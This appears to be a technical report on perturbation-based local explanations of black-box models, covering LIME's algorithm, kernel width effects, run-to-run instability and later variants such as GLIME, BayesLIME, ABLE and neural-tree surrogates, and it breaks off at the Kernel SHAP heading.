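# Perturbation-based local explanations of black-box models

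## What these explanations are and what they need from a model

A perturbation-based local explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave one particular output for one particular input. An analyst produces it by altering the input, recording how the output changes, and summarizing those changes in a readable form, such as a score for each word of a text, a heat map over a photograph, or a short rule. The analyst doesn't need to know how the model works internally. A bank could explain a rejected loan application this way whether it used a large neural network or a formula in a spreadsheet.

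A black box is a model that someone uses only through its inputs and outputs. The term describes how the person uses the model, whatever is inside it, so even a one-page decision tree is a black box to someone who can only submit inputs and read the outputs. A query is a request for a prediction on one input, and a perturbation is a deliberate change to the input.

People want such explanations because many accurate models are opaque. *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (Robnik-Šikonja, 2018) gives as examples neural networks, support vector machines and combinations of many models, such as random forests. It argues that readable models such as decision trees often predict less well, though advocates of self-explaining models dispute this. Different people also want different things from an explanation. In a lending example from *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya,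 Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), a rejected applicant wants to know what to change before applying again, while a bank executive wants assurance that the model behaves reasonably across all applicants.

### Local or global, post-hoc or self-explaining

The applicant and the executive need explanations of different scope. Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, call an explanation local if it justifies the model's prediction on a specific input, and global if it reveals how the model's predictive process works independently of any particular input. They also classify explanations by how they are produced. A self-explaining approach generates the explanation at the same time as the prediction, using information the model emits while predicting. A post-hoc approach performs an additional operation after the model has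 predicted.

The two distinctions cross, which gives four combinations:

- Local and post-hoc: LIME, which takes a finished prediction and fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to imitate the black box near that one input.
- Local and self-explaining: a neural network with an attention layer, which computes a weight for each word on the way to its prediction. A reader can inspect the weights, though Danilevsky and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about how much they explain.
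- Global and post-hoc: a short list of rules that a bank trains on the predictions of its existing loan model, to get an overview of a system it does not want to replace. This is one of the options Arya and colleagues suggest for the executive.
- Global and self-explaining: a decision tree, whose branches are the complete account of how it predicts.

Of the 50 language-processing papers that Danilevsky and colleagues sorted, 46 offered local explanations, 35 of them self-explaining and 11 post-hoc. The methods that follow were therefore a minority approach in that field in 2020. The survey lists gradient-based scores, which measure how fast the output changes as an input value changes, under both local headings. Either label is reasonable, since the scores require an extra calculation but that calculation uses only the model's own components. This report counts them as post-hoc because of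 the extra calculation.

Arya and colleagues caution that a "self-explaining" model can give a reason for each prediction and still be opaque as a whole. They therefore reserve "directly interpretable" for models that most people could understand by looking at them, such as a small decision tree.

### Model-agnostic or model-specific

Explanation methods also differ in what they require of the model. Model-agnostic methods work on any model because they only query it, while model-specific methods depend on how a certain kind of model works inside. Post-hoc methods can be either, though people often confuse post-hoc with model-agnostic because LIME and its relatives are both. Mitros and Mac Namee (2018), in *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models*, divide post-hoc methods into those that explain what a model has learned overall and those that explain a particular prediction,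 and find model-agnostic and model-specific examples of each.

Gradient methods give local, post-hoc explanations but are not model-agnostic. The analyst takes a finished prediction and computes the derivative of the output with respect to each input value, for instance how much the score for "cat" would rise if one pixel became slightly brighter. This calculation normally runs backwards through the network's internal weights, and it requires a model that has derivatives. A decision tree has no useful ones because its output changes in jumps. For such models, Robnik-Šikonja describes fitting a smooth classifier that mimics the original and explaining that classifier instead.

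Permutation importance is model-agnostic but not local. To measure how much a model relies on one column of a table, the analyst shuffles that column's values among the rows and records how much the model's error rises. This requires only queries to the model and the correct answers. The result is a single number for the column over the whole dataset, so it would not explain an individual applicant's rejection.

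Altering the input does not by itself make a method model-agnostic. Arya and colleagues' software toolkit includes a method that searches for the features that are just enough to keep a classification when present, and for those that must be absent for it to hold. They classify this method as a "white-box" explainer, a type that generally needs access to model internals such as the loss function, which measures the error that training reduces.

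The terms "model-agnostic" and "model-specific" describe the procedure for computing an explanation, and procedures of both kinds can produce the same scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, describes two model-agnostic ways of estimating SHAP scores and four more that each suit a particular type of model. For a linear model with independent inputs, computing the scores requires no queries to the model, because each input's score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average value.

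Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, give a practical reason for accepting the restriction to queries. When a better model of a different type replaces the old one, users of a model-specific method have to learn to read a new kind of explanation. With a general method they don't, and they can also compare how two quite different models treat the same case. However, a general method cannot use shortcuts based on the model's structure, so it needs more queries.

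### What query access means

At a minimum, the model must return a prediction for any input the analyst constructs, even an unnatural one such as a photograph with grey holes in it or a sentence with half its words missing. An archive of past predictions is not enough, because it may lack the comparisons the explanation needs. For example, a bank's records probably contain no applicant who matches a rejected one in everything except income.

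Scores from the model are much more useful than bare labels. Suppose a spam filter gives an email a spam probability of 0.98, and deleting the word "winner" lowers this to 0.71. The label is "spam" both times, so an analyst who receives only labels would record no effect. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method can still run on labels, because their definition of a classifier treats a label as a score of 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, but each query then yields much less information.

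The analyst also needs a lot of queries. If d parts of the input can be switched on or off, there are 2^d possible combinations, which is 1,024 for ten parts and more than a billion for thirty. Removing one part at a time needs only d altered inputs plus the original. But several of the better-known ways of summarising the effects, including those of LIME, RISE and SHAP, would in principle require every combination, so in practice researchers use a sample. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain the classification of handwritten digits, treating each pixel as a part. The images have 784 pixels, so there are more than 10^230 combinations. The number of queries matters to anyone who pays for each one or whose model takes a second to answer.

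### What the user has to supply

Besides having query access, the user must divide the input into components, the parts that the explanation can switch on or off. A component might be a word, a patch of an image or a column of a table. This choice limits what the explanation can show. If the components are single words, the explanation cannot give the phrase "not bad" its own score, and if they are single pixels, switching one off will hardly change the output of a good image classifier. For photographs, LIME groups neighbouring pixels into larger patches called superpixels.

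Let f be the model and x the input whose prediction needs explaining. The input has d components, and a mask z is a list of d ones and zeros, with a 1 for each component that stays and a 0 for each one that is removed. We write fₓ(z) for the model's output after altering x as z specifies. The mask of all ones leaves the input unchanged, so fₓ(1, 1, …, 1) = f(x).

Most models expect a value in every position, so an analyst who removes a component must put another value, called the replacement value, in its place. Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's conventions for text and images. When the model receives a text as word counts, a removed word gets a count of zero, and in an image, a removed superpixel takes the average colour of its neighbours. Tables often have no natural blank. An applicant's age cannot be zero, and an average age would still give the model a specific age instead of marking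 it as missing. A common solution is to keep a sample of other inputs, called background data, fill the gap with values from it, and average the resulting predictions. This multiplies the number of queries, since every mask needs one query for each background row.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods that give each component a share of the prediction. It concludes that all such methods rely on assumptions, and that studies should report what they took "absent" to mean. That seems right, and the two-symptom example below shows how much an explanation can depend on that choice.

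### Three choices that define a method

Many methods in the literature share a common structure. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that three choices specify each of 26 existing methods: how the method removes components, which output it explains, and how it summarises the effects.

The analyst can remove components by setting them to zero or to some default such as grey, blurring them, filling them in with a generative model, or averaging over background data. There are two ways to average. Take a model that prices flats from floor area and number of rooms, and suppose the analyst removes the number of rooms for a flat of 40 square metres. Drawing room counts from all flats in the data will sometimes produce a 40-square-metre flat with eight rooms, which may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Drawing only from flats of about that size avoids this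 problem, but it requires estimating how the number of rooms varies with floor area, and this kind of estimate becomes hard when there are many columns. The two methods give the same result if the columns are independent, but generally not otherwise. Covert and colleagues also point out that blurring doesn't fully remove a component, since a blurred mountain still looks like a mountain.

The output being explained is usually the model's prediction for one class on one input. It could instead be the model's error on that input, or its error over a whole dataset, which would make the explanation global. Even a single prediction can be measured on different scales. In the spam example, a fall from 0.98 to 0.71 and a fall from 0.60 to 0.33 are the same size in probability. In log-odds (the logarithm of the probability divided by its complement), the first fall is about 3.0 and the second about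 1.1. An analyst could reverse the ranking of two words by changing the scale.

The summary is necessary because 2^d numbers are too many to read. Most methods reduce them to an attribution, a number for each component measuring how much it contributed to the prediction. Others pick out a small set of components that matter most. The table below gives Covert and colleagues' classification of five methods.

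| Method | How it removes components | Output it studies | How it summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Sets them to a fixed value | Prediction on one input | Drop in output when one component goes |
| LIME, for images | Sets them to a default such as grey | Prediction on one input | Coefficients of a fitted additive model |
| RISE | Sets them to zero | Prediction on one input | Average output when the component stays |
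| Kernel SHAP | Averages over background data | Prediction on one input | Shapley value, an average effect over all orders of adding components |
| Permutation importance | Takes values from other rows | Error over a dataset | Rise in error when one component goes |

Any option for one choice can be combined with any option for the others, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods this way. When two methods disagree about a prediction, the reason may therefore have little to do with the characteristic either is named for. Occlusion and permutation importance summarise in the same way but differ in the other choices, while occlusion and RISE differ only in how they summarise.

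The framework's 26 methods do not include Anchors or counterfactual search, because Anchors returns a rule and counterfactual search returns an altered input. Users of these two methods still face much the same decisions about how to alter inputs, which output to watch and what to report.

### One symptom at a time

Lundberg and Lee used a very small model in a study of how people assign credit for an outcome. It turns two symptoms into a sickness score:

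| Fever | Cough | Mask z | Score fₓ(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | (1, 1) | 2 |
| yes | no | (1, 0) | 5 |
| no | yes | (0, 1) | 5 |
| no | no | (0, 0) | 0 |

This is medically odd, because a patient with one symptom scores as sicker than a patient with both. But it is a convenient test case because the effect of each symptom depends on whether the other is present. It also has only two components and four possible masks, so you can check everything by hand.

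The most obvious way to explain the score of 2 for the patient with both symptoms is to remove each symptom in turn and see how the score changes. In general, the attribution of component i is the original output minus the output without i. Covert and colleagues connect this to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every circumstance but one.

- Without fever the score is 5, so the attribution of fever is 2 − 5 = −3.
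- Without cough the score is also 5, so the attribution of cough is 2 − 5 = −3.

Both numbers correctly describe the effect of removing one symptom alone. If this patient's fever went away and nothing else changed, the score would go up by 3. But the numbers don't explain where the score of 2 came from. Each symptom has a negative attribution, and the two add up to −6, yet together the symptoms raise the score by 2, from 0 for a patient with neither.

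This happens because one-at-a-time removal never uses the last of the table's four rows. Every comparison keeps the other symptom present, so the jump from 0 to 5 that a first symptom produces is left out. If the analyst instead starts from a patient with no symptoms and adds one, each symptom gets +5, and the total of 10 is also wrong.

The −3 also depends on the replacement value. Here, removing fever meant setting it to "no fever", a natural choice for a symptom. The analyst could instead average over background data in which a fraction p of patients have a fever. The expected score without knowledge of the fever is then 2p + 5(1 − p), and the attribution becomes −3(1 − p). For the same model and patient, the attribution is −2.7 if one background patient in ten has a fever, and 0 if the background data come from a fever ward where every patient has one. In the second case, the fever appears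 to have no effect on the score.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko describe a different failure, in which the effects vanish. The expression "1 OR 1" equals 1, and it still equals 1 if you hide either value, because the remaining 1 is enough to determine the result. Removing one value at a time therefore gives both an attribution of zero, even though the result depends only on them. This is probably the more common problem in practice, because real inputs contain a lot of redundancy. A film review that contains both "dreadful" and "unwatchable" may remain just as negative if you remove one of them.

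Removing one input at a time can still show which inputs matter, and it takes very few queries. Robnik-Šikonja works through a case where three binary inputs determine the answer by parity (whether the number of ones is odd) and a fourth is irrelevant. Hiding any of the three reduces a perfect model to chance, so its probability for the right answer falls from 1 to 0.5, and each gets an attribution of 0.5. The irrelevant input gets 0. However, the three attributions total 1.5, while knowing all the inputs raises the probability by only 0.5 above a blind guess. To divide a prediction properly among components that interact or duplicate each other, an analyst has to measure the effect of removing several at once.

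### Work before 2016

Researchers understood most of this before today's standard methods appeared. In 2008 Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko published the method later named EXPLAIN, which removes one feature at a time by trying each of its possible values and weighting the predictions by how common those values are. Vincent Lemaire and colleagues proposed a similar approach the same year. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) distinguished explaining individual data points from the older practice of extracting features relevant to all of them. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method, IME, considers all subsets of features. Their 2009 version retrained the model for each subset, which requires much more than query access, but their 2010 version worked on a single trained model and used sampling to keep the number of queries manageable. Their *Explaining prediction models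 and individual predictions with feature contributions* (2014) presented a method for any classification or regression model. In computer vision, Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether an image classifier located the object or relied on its surroundings, so in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) they moved a grey square across the picture and monitored the classifier's output at each position. Danilevsky and colleagues credit LIME (2016) with pioneering input perturbation. Earlier methods had already altered inputs and observed the output, so the credit is fair only for the specific step of perturbing an input at random and training a simple model on the results.

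## LIME: a simple model fitted around one prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) generates many random variations of an input and fits a simple model to the black box's predictions for them. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) reasoned that a complicated model may be impossible to summarise as a whole but still behave roughly like a sum of separate effects near any one input. LIME estimates these effects. In their opening example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

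### The algorithm

To explain the prediction for an input x, LIME takes these steps:

1. Divide x into components, such as words or image patches.
2. Draw a random mask. LIME first picks how many components to keep and then which ones.
3. Rebuild an input from the mask, with a replacement value wherever a component is missing.
4. Query the black box on the rebuilt input and record its score.
5. Weight the sample by its closeness to x. Repeat steps 2 to 5 several thousand times.
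6. Use the Lasso, a form of regression, to select the K components that best account for the recorded scores.
7. Fit a weight for each of the K components by least squares. These weights are the attributions.

The fitted surrogate is a linear function of the mask, g(z) = b + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d, where wᵢ is the attribution of component i and the intercept b is the surrogate's prediction when every component is gone. LIME looks for the g that minimises

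Σ π(z) · (fₓ(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the sampled masks. The function π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) is the kernel. It equals 1 for the unaltered input and falls towards 0 as the distance D between the altered input and x grows, and the kernel width σ sets how fast it falls. Ω(g) penalises complexity. In LIME it is zero if g has at most K non-zero weights and infinite otherwise.

Trying every set of K components would take too long, so LIME uses the Lasso as a shortcut. The Lasso charges a price for the total absolute size of the weights. At a high enough price, every weight is zero. As the price falls, components enter the model, and LIME stops when it has K of them. The price also shrinks the weights of the components that have entered, so LIME discards those weights and refits them by least squares. (ContextCite later used a sparse surrogate to trace a language model's answer to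 its prompt.)

Ribeiro and colleagues reported that LIME, using 5,000 samples, explained a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest in under three seconds on a laptop. It took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, a large image classifier.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin acknowledged two limits of LIME. An explanation based on which patches are present or absent cannot show why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because every patch has the tone. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to x, no linear surrogate will match it there. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the samples and showing the user the result, which researchers now call local fidelity.

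### Text, images and tables

For text, D is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors of word counts. The black box can use any internal representation of the text, and the explanation will still be in terms of words.

For images, where the components are superpixels, D is the Euclidean distance. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain why Inception gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32 for a picture of an acoustic guitar. The highlighted patches showed the fretboard, so the mistake was understandable.

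*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the different method that the public software uses for tables. The software cuts each numerical column into bins, by default four that each hold a quarter of the data. For every sample and every column, it picks a bin at random and then draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. The component is "on" if the value falls in the same bin as the original. The user therefore learns that "age between 28 and 37" raised the score, rather than only that age mattered.

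However, "on" now means only that a value falls in the same bin as the original. Two loan applicants who share a bin in every column get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model scores them differently. Two nearly identical applicants on either side of a bin boundary can get quite different explanations.

The number of bins also affects the weights. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that for a linear model, a column's weight is the model's coefficient times the amount by which the average value in the input's bin exceeds the mean of the other bins' averages. Suppose a column's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10, the model multiplies the column by 3, and the input's value is 1. With four bins, the input's bin averages 2.5 and the others average −0.83, so the weight is 10. With five bins, the input's bin and the others both average 0, so the weight is 0 even though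 the model still multiplies the column by 3.

The software also draws each column independently, which can produce unrealistic rows. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) applied an anomaly detector to LIME's samples for 250 predictions on the Adult income dataset. The detector flagged 35.9% of the samples as anomalous, compared with 4.2% when the columns were sampled jointly. LIME's surrogates are therefore fitted partly to the black box's predictions for unrealistic rows.

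### The sickness score

The two-symptom example has only four masks, so LIME can query all of them and there is no sampling noise. Let D² be the number of symptoms removed, and write a = exp(−1/σ²). The patient with both symptoms then gets a weight of 1 in the regression, the two patients with one symptom get a each, and the patient with neither gets a². Weighted least squares gives both symptoms the same attribution:

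w = (5a − 3) / (1 + a)

This is a weighted average of the two effects found earlier: the effect when the other symptom is present (−3) has weight 1, and the effect when it is absent (+5) has weight a.

| Kernel width σ | a | Attribution of each symptom | Surrogate's score, both symptoms (true score 2) | Surrogate's score, no symptoms (true score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | −2.86 | 2.00 | 7.71 |
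| 1 | 0.37 | −0.85 | 2.58 | 4.28 |
| 1.4 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 3.13 | 3.12 |
| 2 | 0.78 | +0.50 | 3.53 | 2.53 |
| 5 | 0.96 | +0.92 | 3.92 | 2.08 |

As the kernel narrows, the attribution approaches −3, the result of removing one symptom at a time. As it widens, the attribution approaches +1. The sign changes at a = 0.6, or a σ of about 1.4, where LIME would report that neither symptom has any effect. The model and the patient are the same in every row. The last two columns show that the surrogate never fits all four cases, because no sum of separate effects can. (Kernel SHAP fits the same kind of surrogate with a different formula for the sample weights.)

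The intercept also affects the attribution here. Ribeiro and colleagues leave it out of their formula, but the software that Garreau and von Luxburg analysed includes it. Without an intercept, the attribution would be (2 + 5a)/(2 + a), which is positive at every width.

### Choosing which predictions to show

Someone judging a whole model can read only a limited number of explanations, B. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a procedure called submodular pick to choose B predictions that together give a good overview of the model.

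The procedure first runs LIME on every input in a collection. It then gives each component an importance, the square root of the sum of its absolute weights over all inputs. The coverage of a set of explanations is the total importance of the components that appear in at least one of them. Finding the set with the highest coverage is computationally hard, so the procedure builds a set greedily, repeatedly adding the explanation that increases coverage most. Coverage is submodular, meaning that an explanation adds less when more is already covered, so the greedy set is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

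Suppose that "God" appears in the explanations of documents 1, 2 and 3, "posting" in those of 1 and 2, and "Bible" only in that of 4, always with a weight of 1. Their importances are √3, √2 and 1. The procedure picks document 1 first, which gives a coverage of about 3.1. Document 2 would add no further coverage, so the procedure picks document 4 second.

The result is a well-chosen sample of local explanations, which falls short of a global explanation. Because coverage uses absolute weights, a word that counts towards a class in one document and against it in another is treated as covered once either document is picked, so the user may never see the reversal. The method also needs components that recur across inputs, as words do. Superpixels don't recur, and Ribeiro and colleagues left the case of images open.

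### The experiments of 2016

The first test was whether LIME finds the features a model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, restricting them so that no prediction depended on more than ten words. They then used LIME to pick ten words per prediction. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of the words the model had used, for both types of model and both sets of reviews. A greedy method that removed single words did much worse on the decision trees, because removing one word often didn't change the prediction. This is good evidence for using LIME rather than removing words one at a time. But the models were much simpler than the ones people need LIME to explain, and the test didn't measure whether LIME's weights had the right size or sign.

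The second test was a choice between two classifiers that sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". One was trained on the original posts, and the other on a version from which the researchers had removed many features that wouldn't generalise. The researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject to find out which classifier was better.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out newsgroup posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
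|---|---|---|
| Trained on original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who chose by test accuracy would have picked the wrong classifier. LIME's explanations showed that the first classifier relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

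Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers explanations from both classifiers, six words for each of six documents, and asked which classifier would do better in the real world. The 100 participants in each condition were good at picking the better one, and those shown LIME explanations with submodular pick did best. Since the greedy explanations also worked well, much of the benefit probably came from seeing any reasonable list of influential words. In a follow-up, other workers used the explanations to mark words for deletion. After three rounds, averaging 3.6 minutes each, the worse classifier did much better on the web pages.

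In the best-known experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without it. The students answered questions about the classifier, then saw the same ten images with LIME's explanations and answered again.

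| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The jump from 12 to 25 is large, and it's hard to see what besides the explanations could have caused most of it. The fall in trust is weaker evidence, because the experiment had no good classifier and no comparison group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. So we can't tell whether explanations help people trust the right models or just make them more suspicious.

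### Why reruns disagree

LIME's masks are random, so two runs on the same input fit the surrogate to different data. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise because of how it weights samples. But Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, give an example from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, in which LIME produced contradictory attributions with 100 samples and with 2,000.

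Taking more samples does solve this problem. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the weights settle on fixed values as the number of samples grows, and gave a formula for those values. *GLIME* (2023) derived a sample size that guarantees stable weights. That size has several factors, including 2^(4d) and e^(4/σ²), where d is the number of components and σ is the kernel width. For 20 components, the first of these alone is about 10^24. This is a worst-case guarantee, and LIME's weights usually settle with far fewer samples, but having many components or a narrow kernel does increase the number needed.

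LIME's explanations can vary between runs because random masks are rarely close to the original input. If LIME decides by coip flip whether to keep each of 20 components, as the *GLIME* analysis assumes, then on average only one of 5,000 masks will remove two components or fewer. LIME's weighting was meant to protect it from noise, but a narrow kernel partly causes the noise by giving almost all the weight to the few nearest samples, so the explanation depends on which ones were drawn.

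GLIME addresses this by building the kernel into the sampling, so that most samples are close to the input and none are wasted. In *ABLE*, Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) compared GLIME with LIME on 18 combinations of dataset and neural network. They added slight noise to each input and measured the overlap between the five most important features before and after, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.90 for GLIME and 0.88 for LIME. Local fidelity was the same for both.

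Another variant, DLIME, uses clustering to select real rows from the training data instead of sampling randomly. Repeated runs always give the same explanation, but that explanation can still be wrong, and the method requires access to the training data.

### What kernel width does

Garreau and von Luxburg's formula gives the weights LIME computes on a table without sampling noise. When the kernel is very wide, a component's weight is the average output over samples that keep the component minus the average over samples that don't. For the sickness score, this is 3.5 − 2.5 = 1, as before.

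Some of their results are reassuring. A column that the model never uses gets a weight of zero. If the model adds up a separate effect for each column, each weight depends only on its own column. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) likewise found that LIME gives meaningful explanations of linear models and simple decision trees. For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that LIME's weights for smooth models resemble integrated gradients added up over each superpixel. (Integrated gradients average the model's gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one.)

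The difficulties come mostly from interactions, as in the sickness score. When Garreau and von Luxburg varied the kernel width for a model trained on wine data, one of the weights changed sign. A user could therefore read a feature as evidence for or against the prediction, depending on a setting that few users look at. Their earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), showed that some widths can make an important feature disappear from the explanation, even for a linear model. But that analysis measured distance differently from the software, where the width doesn't affect the weights for a linear model.

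They also state that all weights go to zero as the kernel narrows, whereas the sickness score's attribution goes to −3. The discrepancy probably arises because the software adds a small penalty for large weights (a ridge penalty). The data normally outweigh this penalty, but not when the kernel is so narrow that altered samples barely count. With 5,000 samples and the default penalty, the attribution would be only about −1.5 at σ = 0.37, and it would fade to zero below that. A user who keeps narrowing the kernel to get a "more local" explanation therefore ends up with weights that are all close to zero.

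Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a wide kernel for this reason and are satisfied with the default, though the default is not very local. They give the default width for d columns as √(0.75d), while Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, give it as 0.75√d. In the kernel that Garreau and von Luxburg describe, which has 2σ² in place of σ², a sample with every column changed still gets 51% of the unaltered input's weight under the first width and 41% under the second. Each symptom's attribution would be +0.34 or +0.13.

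Shrestha and colleagues object that such a kernel isn't truly local, and their measurements support the objection. For a neural network trained on wine data, LIME's surrogate typically differed from the network's predicted probability by 0.06 at a kernel width of 0.1 and by 0.50 at the default width. An error of 0.50 in a probability makes the surrogate nearly useless. Users therefore have to choose between the steadier weights of a wide kernel and the better description of the neighbourhood that a narrow one gives.

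Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, argue that LIME can give weight to features that don't affect the prediction. They consider a model that uses features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is negative, and features 3 and 4 when it is positive. For an input with a negative feature 6, features 3 and 4 are irrelevant. But LIME's samples also change feature 6, and when it becomes positive the model uses features 3 and 4, so they can receive weight.

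Whether this is an error depends on what the user wants to know. The explanation misleads a rejected applicant who asks which facts the model used, but it is accurate for an analyst who asks how the model treats people somewhat like the applicant. In practice, the kernel width determines which of these questions LIME answers, and the output doesn't indicate which one it is.

### Uncertainty estimates

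Slack and colleagues introduced BayesLIME, which keeps LIME's surrogate but treats its weights as uncertain. It assumes that the black box's output equals the surrogate's prediction plus a random error, with larger errors allowed for samples farther from the input being explained. The most probable weights are the same as LIME's, but each comes with a credible interval, a range that should contain the true weight with, say, 95% probability. If the intervals of two features overlap heavily, the order of those features is uncertain.

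The intervals are well calibrated. Slack and colleagues computed 95% intervals from 100 samples and checked how often they contained the weight that LIME gives with 10,000 samples. The intervals contained that weight between 91.4% and 97.2% of the time across 13 sets of tabular data and images.

The same mathematics can be used to predict how many more queries an explanation needs. The number grows with the inverse square of the interval's width, so halving the interval takes about four times as many samples. Explanations for images of the handwritten digit 4 needed between 200 and 20,000 samples, depending on the image and the precision. A fixed default of 5,000 is therefore too many for some inputs and too few for others.

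BayesLIME can also choose its queries, favouring samples where the surrogate's prediction is most uncertain. On photographs of French bulldogs, explanations settled after a couple of hundred queries with this method, compared with more than 1,000 with random sampling. Explanations from BayesLIME and a similar version of Kernel SHAP were on average 53% more stable under small changes to the input.

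This is the most useful of the repairs, because it adds information without making the explanation harder to read. But the "true" weight in the calibration test is the one LIME would report with many samples, and that weight may describe the model poorly. In the sickness example, the intervals would shrink to nothing around −0.85 at one width and around +0.50 at another. BayesLIME's separate estimate of the surrogate's error would show that both fit badly, but the user still wouldn't know which sign to believe.

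### New ways of sampling

A linear surrogate can fail if its samples don't show where the model's answer changes. Khadka and colleagues argue that when an input lies far from the decision boundary, where the model switches from one class to another, LIME's samples may nearly all get the same answer and reveal little about what separates the classes. Their method, ABLE, starts from 150 points very close to the input. It pushes each point until the predicted class flips, then pushes it back until the class flips again. ABLE then fits a logistic regression to the resulting pairs of points, which lie on either side of the boundary.

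Fidelity here is R², the share of the variation in the black box's output that the surrogate reproduces. LIME averaged 0.50, the version of ABLE that uses only queries averaged 0.83, and three versions that use gradients averaged 0.88 to 0.91. Of the ABLE versions, only the one that uses only queries is model-agnostic. It took two to four seconds per explanation, about 20 times as long as LIME.

The comparison somewhat favours ABLE, because the researchers scored each method on samples from its own neighbourhood. ABLE's was tiny, and almost any smooth model is close to linear over a small enough region. But ABLE's fidelity held up when they enlarged its radius fivefold, so the small neighbourhood probably doesn't explain all of its advantage. LIME still did clearly better in one case, a network called TabNet on the Adult data, where it scored 0.95 against 0.74 for query-only ABLE. ABLE's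 weights also describe something slightly different, the nearest stretch of boundary rather than the model's behaviour at the input itself.

Another option is to use more realistic samples. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, sampling the columns jointly cut the surrogate's average error at the explained input from 0.089 to 0.043. The samples also differed in how widely they spread, so realism may not explain the whole improvement. Across the better-controlled sampling schemes, the attributions changed more than the fidelity did. Two surrogates can imitate a model about equally well and still disagree about which features matter, so a high fidelity score is not enough to show that an explanation is right.

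### Non-linear surrogates

HF-LIME, by Shrestha and colleagues, replaces the linear surrogate with a piecewise-linear model, in which a feature's slope can change at certain values. It fits this model to samples drawn from a ball around the input. Its error was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's across five datasets, three types of model and six kernel widths. The test samples came from the same kind of ball as HF-LIME's training samples, which gave it an advantage over LIME.

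The study also included LEMON, an earlier method that samples from a ball but keeps a linear surrogate, and its error was 47% lower than LIME's. Most of the improvement therefore came from better sampling, which doesn't make the explanation harder to interpret. The non-linear surrogate removed about a third of the remaining error, but the single number per feature that HF-LIME reports can't fully describe that surrogate. For example, a piecewise-linear model can represent a score that rises whether a feature goes up or down from its current value, but a single number can't.

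Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, go further. Their surrogate starts as an ordinary decision tree. They convert it into a small neural network with gradual instead of abrupt splits, and then train it to match the black box more closely. They tested it on eight datasets, with a neural network as the black box. Four of them show the range of results, with fidelity again measured by R² and stability by the similarity of explanations between reruns:

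| Dataset | Fidelity, linear | Fidelity, ordinary tree | Fidelity, neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ames Housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The neural tree had the highest fidelity on seven of the eight datasets, sometimes by a wide margin. The exception was Ames Housing, where the plain linear surrogate was best. On California Housing, an ordinary tree achieved most of the gain. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that lower stability can be a benefit, because varied explanations raise the chance of finding the most faithful one. This isn't convincing, because a user who runs the method once can't tell whether they got that explanation.

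The neural tree is also harder to interpret than an ordinary decision tree, where an input follows a single path and that path is the explanation. Because the neural tree's splits are gradual, every leaf contributes to the prediction, and a single path only approximates how the tree reached it. The alternative is to report the surrogate's gradient, which means explaining one neural network with the gradient of another.

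## Kernel SHAP: a prediction divided among its features

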